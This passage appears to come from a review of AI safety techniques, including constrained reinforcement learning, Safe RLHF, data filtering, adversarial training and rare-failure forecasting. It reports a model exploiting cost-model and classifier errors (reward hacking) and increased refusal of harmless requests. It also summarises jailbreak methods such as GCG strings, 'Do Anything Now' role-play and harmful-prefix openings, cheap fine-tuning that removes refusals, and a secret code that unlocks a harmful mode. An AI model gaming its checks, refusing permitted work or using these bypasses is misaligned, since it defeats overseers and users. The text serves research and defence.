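In this formula, ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy replaces the old one for a single action.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an excess of about 1,400 × ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07.

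It also assumes that each update solves the problem exactly, using true averages. The practical algorithm estimates those averages from sampled episodes and replaces the cost and reward with linear approximations, so it can take a bad step and break the limit. When that happens, it makes updates that reduce the cost and ignore the reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the rival method FOCOPS, notes that this recovery is often difficult.

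In experiments, CPO did better than its bound suggests. Simulated robots, controlled by neural networks with thousands of parameters, had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit through most of training. A Lagrangian method usually ended training within the limit but sometimes far exceeded it along the way. Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost, as a safety margin, which almost cancelled out the approximation errors.

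### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose a collision has a cost of 10,000 and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. A robot that collides in one episode out of 400, and incurs no other cost, averages exactly 25 and meets the limit. The table compares this robot with one that never collides but spends a little time in a marked zone in every episode, and with one that collides less often.

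| Robot | Average cost | Chance of a cost above 25 | Average cost in the worst 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 25 in every episode | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Collision in 1 of 400 episodes | 25 | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| Collision in 1 of 2,000 episodes | 5 | 0.05% | 500 |

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode. If the cost may exceed 25 in at most 0.1 per cent of episodes, the robot that collides once in 400 fails. The one that collides once in 2,000 passes, and would still pass if each collision were a thousand times worse. A tail-risk constraint accounts for severity. *TRC* (2023) uses conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, as in the last column. A limit of 25 on that column rules out both robots that collide.

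Stricter constraints don't make rare events easier to observe. If a robot collides in one in 400 episodes on average, and the training program estimates the cost from 20 episodes per update, there is a 95 per cent chance that those 20 episodes include no collisions.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no positive limit makes sense when any violation would be a catastrophe, so they set the limit to zero. Since costs can't be negative in this setting, an average of zero rules out even rare disasters. But a zero limit makes training harder. The multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit, so the agent may become far too cautious. CPO spends much of its time on recovery updates. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share, usually 75 per cent, of the cost reduction that each update could achieve, so the rest of the update can go towards raising the reward.

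### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and replaces any that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The shield leaves the agent in control until the distance to the nearest obstacle has fallen almost to 25 metres, and then brakes. If the obstacles stand still and the brakes work as modelled, the car never hits one, however badly the agent drives. This guarantee is deterministic and holds from the start of training. A barrier certificate can also define a shield's safe states, as the stopping distance does here.

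On an icy road, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. A shield designed for a dry road would not brake until the car was 25 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 17 metres per second. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need accurate models and can take a lot of computation to run.

The guarantee also applies to the agent and the shield together. An agent trained with a shield may never have learned to brake, so removing the shield could make it more dangerous than an agent trained without one.

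### How often trained agents break their limits

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven constrained or cost-aware methods on eight simulated robot tasks, at three difficulty levels each. For comparison, they included PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. They trained every method for 500 million steps, usually with ten random seeds, and considered a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

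PPO met this standard in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, met it in 23, FOCOPS in 20, and the weakest of the seven methods in 6. Most of the PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS failures were near misses, such as an average of 25.1. But the test covers only the average, so an agent that passes at 24.9 may exceed 25 in many episodes.

The table gives average reward and average cost for five tasks at the hardest level.

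| Task | PPO (no limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 25.7 / 193 | 7.0 / 19 | 63.6 / 27 |
| Push a block to a moving goal | 49.5 / 461 | 5.8 / 25 | 40.8 / 24 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 206 / 106 | 18.5 / 23 | 125 / 24 |
| Run as a humanoid below a speed limit | 2,583 / 607 | 844 / 15 | 79 / 5 |
| Walk with four of six feet off the ground | 15.6 / 136 | 0.0 / 1 | 0.0 / 1 |

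PPO-Lagrangian, the most reliable method, earned between 67 and 100 per cent less reward than PPO on these tasks. FOCOPS earned only 18 per cent less than PPO on the block-pushing task, but 97 per cent less on the humanoid task. It earned more than PPO on the hazards task, which suggests that PPO had not found a very good policy there.

Poor tuning explains some of the lost reward. In the easiest version of the block task, Tomilin and colleagues raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, at the same average cost, by changing one general setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. Untuned PPO earned 64.5 on that task. A developer who compares methods at their default settings may therefore overestimate how much reward is lost by adding safety constraints.

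Final results also don't show whether a method broke the limit during training. On the easiest humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods finished within the limit but had exceeded it earlier. For one of them, P3O, the average excess was larger than the limit itself. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would do harm with a real robot.

Wagner and colleagues ran a stricter test with a limit of zero and counted the episodes with no violations. These are six of the 11 methods they compared on a task in which a simple robot must reach goals among hazards.

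| Method | Episodes without a violation (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15 | 7.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34 | 6.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68 | 2.4 |
| CPO | 86 | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 88 | −2.5 |

The two safest methods did the task worse than a robot that stands still, and they broke the rule in at least 12 per cent of episodes. SB-TRPO reached 98 to 100 per cent safety on three easier tasks. On the harder ones, no method came close to perfect safety, and Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the system is in use.

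### Limiting harm from a language model

Constrained reinforcement learning can also train a language model, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this using human feedback. In ordinary training with human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better overall. That judgement is confusing when a user asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

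Safe RLHF separates the two judgments:

1. People rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm.
2. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns to predict the harm rankings and the labels, so that unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones below.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, while a multiplier enforces a limit on the average cost.

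Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to have a harm score of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they applied the limit to the average score instead. Averaging weakens the constraint even more here than it does for robots, because safe answers have negative scores that can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. For example, nine answers scoring −3 and one scoring +20 average −0.7, so they pass. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

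The results were nevertheless good. The team started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ran three rounds of training, adding prompts from red-teaming before the second and third. On the team's own test prompts, the share of answers that human raters considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Judging by the human ratings, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. Seven versions with fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well.

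This doesn't rule out a loss of helpfulness from the constraint, because Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point and the same training that limited harm also rewarded helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found a clear trade-off between safety and helpfulness in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that used simulated tools. Plaut trained them directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate constraint. Safer versions were less helpful, and training on both goals at once only produced another point on the same trade-off line. A constrained method might do better, but Plaut didn't test one.

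### The limit applies to an estimate of harm

The harm in an answer cannot be measured directly, unlike a robot's collisions, all of which a simulator can record. Safe RLHF instead limits the output of its cost model, which is another neural network and makes mistakes. In the second and third rounds, the cost model wrongly judged whether about 15 per cent of test answers were safe. The human raters whose judgments it learned from agreed with each other on safety only about two thirds of the time.

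Training can make the cost model's errors matter more. It favours answers with a high reward and a low cost score, which can include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The language model could therefore become more harmful while fully satisfying the constraint as measured by the cost model. The same problem occurs when a planner exploits mistakes in a learned world model.

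The human ratings are good evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale in Dai and colleagues' experiment, because the raters judged the answers independently of the cost model. Training new cost models on fresh answers in each round probably helped. But the 2.45 per cent figure comes from these ratings, not from the constraint, and applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Most later methods change how the limit works but still rely on a learned cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its own method, LARA, balances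 reward against cost while the model writes its answer. LARA doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an external safeguard and doesn't build safety into the model.

### Holding back data for a safety test

Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one by combining training with certification. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

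1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train the model on the rest, under a stricter limit than the real one, to make it likely to pass.
3. Run the finished model on the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound is the average score plus t × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the chosen confidence. Suppose the limit is zero, the average is −0.5, s is 10, and the confidence is 90 per cent, which makes t about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.30, so the model passes. With 400 prompts and the same average, the bound is 0.14, which is above the limit, so the method returns nothing.

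The method has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. This statistical guarantee requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for unusual ones. It also requires the average score to be roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples.

To give such a guarantee, an algorithm must be able to refuse to return a model, because the data may not be enough to show that any model is safe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which proposed the general approach, points out that an algorithm that never returns anything also satisfies the guarantee. When the algorithm returns no model, a developer may be tempted to keep trying until one passes, but the guarantee covers only a single run. If ten unsafe models each have a 10 per cent chance of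 passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent, even with fresh test prompts every time.

A more basic problem is that a score of zero may not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to place zero at that boundary. Chittepu and colleagues left these labels out and trained their cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons depend on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. The test gives a sound bound on a number, but nobody has established how that number relates to actual harm. Labelled examples could set the position of zero, though the cost model would still make errors.

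The experiments provide only limited support for the guarantee. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch a bad candidate. In one run at each of five limits with a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The extra caution didn't seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

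### How large a model it works on

The largest model in these constrained-training experiments, from Dai and colleagues, has 7 billion parameters, and HC-RLHF's models have 1.5 to 3 billion. The leading language models are far larger, but their size is not an obvious obstacle, because Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a multiplier to a kind of training that developers already use on them. However, it needs separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm in every round, which Dai and colleagues describe as a substantial expense.

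## How well do safety measures built into language models hold up?

Developers of the largest language models try to make them safe by choosing the pre-training data and then training the models to refuse or redirect dangerous requests. There is no formal proof that these measures work, only evidence from testing. Testers search for prompts that bypass the measures, or fine-tune a model to see whether the measures still work afterwards. Fine-tuning tests matter most for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

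### Removing dangerous material

A model can't easily explain something it has never read about. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The filter flagged documents that contained terms from a list. In one version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were removed.

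The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas safeguards added in post-training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps.

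Refusal training is easier to undo than filtering dangerous material out of the training data, probably because it leaves the knowledge in place. An attacker only has to change whether the model uses that knowledge. After filtering, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable texts and much more training. But filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a serious gap for agents, because they routinely search the web and can bring such information into the prompt.

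Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, and a similar version trained without removing the data solved 90.5 per cent.

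Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled its failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model is still a capable hacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a success rate of 33.3 per cent for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, so the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from better general programming, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

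Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend what freely available models can do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so the released version met that goal, while the uncut version would not have.

However, K3.1 Pro is a doubtful test of filtering before pre-training. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares K3's base model and differs mainly in post-training. If so, its pre-training included whatever hacking material was in K3's data, and fine-tuning might restore the lost skill far more easily than in O'Brien's experiment. The 81 per cent score is for the model as Moonshot released it, before any such fine-tuning.

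### Teaching a model about harm, and when

Removing harmful text from training data also keeps a model from learning what harmful text looks like. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary web text and toxic forum posts. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave toxicity a more distinct representation inside the network. The researchers could then reduce toxicity by shifting the model's internal activations away from that representation. Up to a point, models trained on toxic text ended up less toxic after this adjustment than models trained on clean data, with less damage to their other abilities.

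This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. Growing a pathogen requires specific facts, which a model can simply lack. Abuse is a way of behaving, and being able to recognise it may make it easier for a model to avoid. Together, the two results suggest that developers should remove narrow, hazardous knowledge but keep some examples of harmful behaviour.

A middle course is to rewrite harmful text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. They used three techniques:

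- Another model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger.
- The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons.
- A special marker, scattered at random through harmful passages, taught the model to associate such text with a warning.

The researchers introduced this material at the start of pre-training, after 20 per cent of it, or after 60 per cent, and trained each model only on safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout, and before post-training it was the least safe of the four.

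The best starting time depended on how the model was used. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, both before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, a start at about 20 per cent held up best.

The markers also allow a more cautious way of generating text, in which the program develops ten possible continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the warning marker. With this method, introducing the material from the start usually worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. But introducing it later worked better against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request.

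Starting earlier also meant using more safety material in total, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. Sam and colleagues reply that more material didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out quantity as the whole explanation, but training every model on the same amount would be a firmer test.

None of this reduced general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 per cent, and the model with the earliest start scored highest. It answered 12.7 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0 per cent for the model that read only safe text, perhaps because rewriting text preserves facts that are lost when it is deleted.

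### Reasoning about written rules

A model trained on human ratings, even with Safe RLHF, has to pick up the underlying rules by itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches the rules directly:

1. A model receives a request together with a written safety policy, and works out which rules apply before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
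3. The developers fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but leave the policy out of the prompt, so that the model learns to recall it.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly.

Developers hope that a model that knows the rules can apply them to requests unlike any in its training. For example, a harmful question still breaks the same rule when it is translated into a rare language or written in a simple code.

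Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, used a related method on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote its own training answers while reasoning under a policy with 14 categories of risk. For each of about 11,000 English prompts, it wrote a safe and constructive answer, a flat refusal and an unfiltered, harmful answer. The researchers then trained the model with each kind of answer paired with a different secret code, so that the operator could later choose which kind it gives by placing a code in the hidden instructions.

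A classifier built by the researchers gave each answer 2 points if it was safe and useful, 1 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was unsafe. In a manual check of 2,540 answers, the classifier was right 97.5 per cent of the time. In safe mode, the model's score dropped by 3.8 per cent when the test prompts included jailbreaks. The scores of the comparison models, which included the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, dropped by 21.5 per cent on average.

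The model answered these tests with its reasoning switched off. The result therefore shows that training on reasoned answers can give a smaller model robust habits, but it doesn't show how much reasoning about the rules before each reply helps.

As further evidence of robustness, Si and colleagues report that the scores the model assigns to possible first tokens differ clearly between the three modes. This separation could equally be a weakness. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training often affects little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker can get such a model to begin with "Sure, here is how", it tends to continue with the harmful answer. A clear separation at the first token therefore doesn't show that the model would recover after a harmful opening.

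The harmful mode, meant for internal red-teaming, is itself a risk. The operator keeps the mode's code secret, but anyone who obtains both the code and the weights has an unfiltered model without any further training.

### Training against an attacker

Developers usually collect attacks, train the model to resist them, and start again when new ones appear. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and the defender at the same time. Their method, AdvGame, works as follows:

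1. The attacker, a separate language model, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it in two ways.
2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. A judge model compares the answers. On harmful requests, it prefers the answer that better steers the user towards safe information. On harmless ones, it prefers the more helpful answer.
4. Training adjusts the defender towards the preferred answers, and the attacker towards the rewrites that fooled it.

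Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If they rewarded it for any bad response, the attacker could succeed by provoking gibberish, which would teach the defender little. The judge also checks that each rewrite keeps the meaning of the original request, since otherwise the attacker could replace a harmful request with an innocent one.

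The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of attacks that produced harmful answers, and the last row gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attack prompts (HarmBench) | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
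| "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| Optimised strings of characters (GCG) | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |

The gains against PAIR are the most informative, because PAIR adapts its attack to the target model. GCG, whose attacks contain strings of gibberish, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The training covered only readable attacks, and the researchers suggest catching gibberish with a separate filter. The role-play prompts are more worrying, because they are readable and still worked on Llama in 42 per cent of cases.

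Llama also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious, with its compliance rate falling from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. The paper calls the loss of compliance in both models slight, which is fair only for Qwen. On another set of harmless requests, Llama's compliance rate rose from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent, so the problem depends on the type of request. General knowledge hardly changed in either model.

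In further tests on Qwen, 8.5 per cent of attacks from WildJailbreak, another set of attack prompts, succeeded against the full method. The figure was 16.6 per cent when the attacker never improved, and 30.8 per cent when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. A judge that gives absolute scores seems easier to exploit, much as a language model can exploit errors in the cost model of Safe RLHF.

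The theory behind the method adds little assurance. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of the game has a single equilibrium, where neither side can improve its result by changing strategy. But the attacker may still succeed fairly often at that equilibrium, and real training only approximates it.

### Does later fine-tuning undo safety training?

Studies of chatbots have found that fine-tuning can remove safety training cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the refusals of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters for under 200 dollars. Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, without bad intent, weakened refusals, though less severely.

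Plaut expected to see the same in agents and tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to handle carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record before safety training, but asked for the dose afterwards.

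All 19 of the open-weight models tested tended to act at the first opportunity, so there was little safe behaviour to erode. Plaut therefore trained four of them for safety first and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

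A value of 1 means that the second stage preserved the full gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

Much of the contrast with the chatbot studies probably comes from different definitions of safety. A safe chatbot refuses harmful requests, and training it to comply directly opposes that. In ToolEmu, a safe agent checks before it acts, which is often helpful too. Asking for the missing dose earned full marks for safety and two out of three for helpfulness, so training for helpfulness was less likely to remove the habit. Tool use is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Plaut cites other studies in which training agents for helpfulness did weaken their refusals of harmful requests.

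The second stage of training was also gentler than an attack on the safety training would be. It used no harmful examples, and it penalised the model for moving far from its safety-trained version. Plaut argues that this penalty can't explain the result, since the first stage had the same kind of penalty and changed the models much more. Still, an attacker would leave the penalty out.

A less encouraging explanation, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out, is that the helpfulness training was weak. When he gave the helpfulness training first, the safety training that followed erased nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, as one would expect if helpfulness training had little effect in general.

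The finding is good news for developers who want to make a careful agent more useful without starting again. It is not reassuring about models with public weights, because the person fine-tuning them may want to remove the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* is the most promising result so far against that threat, but it covers only one area of knowledge.

### What do these measures cost in capability?

Safety training can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters on human feedback lowered their scores on several standard language tests. Mixing in some of the original pre-training text recovered most of the loss.

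Safety training can reduce capability more in models that reason at length. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters for safety. It became safer but did worse on mathematics and science problems. Training on short refusals reduced accuracy much more than training on safe answers that included reasoning, perhaps because the short examples also taught the model to reason less.

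*SafeWork-R1* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that a model's safety and capability can improve together. The laboratory took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images, and taught it to reason step by step. It then used reinforcement learning to improve general ability alone, followed by general ability, safety and values together. The team chose this order because it had noticed that models tend to become less safe when they are later trained on harder tasks.

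| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Reasoning and knowledge, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Olympiad problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

Safety training may have weakened the model's reasoning even though its reasoning scores rose. The model also learned from the worked solutions of stronger models and practised on general problems, and both would have raised its scores anyway. To measure any loss from safety training, the laboratory would have needed a second model trained the same way but without the safety part. Huang and colleagues added safety training to a finished reasoning model, so their experiment comes closer to isolating its effect on reasoning.

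A version based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is more informative, because that model could already reason well. Its rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 62.0 to 0.2 per cent. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 59.1 to 58.1 per cent, while its score on competition mathematics rose from 67.1 to 74.2 per cent. The training again included general problems, so the safety training may have weakened the model's reasoning and the general problems restored it. That may be good enough for a developer who cares about the finished product.

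*SafeWork-R1* describes the drop in instruction following as insignificant, but the share of failures rose from 13.7 to 25.1 per cent. A model that ignores a required format or length is less useful in many everyday tasks, even if it solves more Olympiad problems.

Some of the safety results should also be read with caution. In the laboratory's red-teaming, the share of harmless responses in long conversations rose from 60.6 to 90.2 per cent. The same safety classifier that supplied rewards during training scored these responses, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that the classifier scores well. The team reviewed responses manually and found that the classifier sometimes failed to give harmful answers a high harm score.

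Plaut found a clearer trade-off between safety and helpfulness in his smaller models. But GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained differently, scored 2.51 out of 3 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness on the same tasks. Phi 4, the most helpful of his four starting models, scored 1.74 and 2.69. Since an agent can score well on both, much of the trade-off in his experiments seems to come from the models and the training method.

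## How much can testing and red-teaming show about a finished model?

Almost everything known about the safety of the largest language models comes from tests. Anyone who can run a model can test it, whatever its size or design. Testing doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't reduce its capability, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a specification. Its main weakness is that it can easily miss a rare fault, even one that a service with millions of users will run into every day.

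### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3/p, so a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is the 3,000 lights in the traffic-light example.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The table assumes a service that processes one billion a day.

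| Failure rate | Tests needed | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A typical evaluation set is too small for any row of the table after the first. A large developer can run three million tests, but at that scale another model usually judges the answers. Suppose this grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If the true failure rate is one in a million, three million tests produce about three harmful answers and 3,000 false alarms, and people then have to tell them apart.

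The tests must also resemble real use and be independent of one another, because a thousand rewordings of ten questions provide far less evidence than a thousand different questions.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They can often compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer in a test. Testers can then measure how close the model came to failing on a request, even when it passed.

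The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises as the set grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. The researchers fit this curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 requests and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, although the tester has never seen a harmful answer.

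To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when predicting misuse across 90,000 requests from 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low and therefore understated the risk.

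A billion requests is more than 10,000 times the largest number in that check. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue, but they couldn't test this. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. That may hold for ordinary users, but an attacker who changes tactics after every refusal will soon send requests unlike the ones tested.

Forecasting how risky the worst request will be isn't enough either, because small risks add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

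### Making rare failures more common

Another approach is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by shifting a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version. The researchers collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. A harmful answer with a probability of 2 per cent in the unsafe version and 0.002 per cent in the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

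With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 that a given request produces a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer. But the estimate will be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers, so their method also works on commercial models. They studied runaway output, in which a model keeps writing far longer than it should. A simplified run looks like this:

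1. Send the model 100 random prompts and keep the ten with the longest answers.
2. Vary those ten until there are 100 prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the ten.
3. Keep the ten longest again and repeat, until some answers reach the length that counts as a failure.

Each round of selection keeps a tenth of the prompts. If 20 of 100 answers are long enough after two rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. The researchers made estimates from as few as 200 answers and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

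This works because length is a matter of degree, so the program can measure whether it is getting closer to a failure. Many other harms have no such scale. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure that picks words at random, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often failures will happen in real use. The figures are better suited to comparing models under the same conditions.

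### Statistical certificates for language models

A statistical certificate turns test results into a guarantee about a stated distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program draws prompts independently from the distribution, a judge counts the acceptable answers, and the standard Clopper–Pearson formula gives a range for the true rate of acceptable answers at a chosen confidence level. If 40 of 100 conversations turn harmful, the 95 per cent interval for the harmful rate runs from about 30 to 50 per cent. If none do, it runs from 0 to 3.6 per cent.

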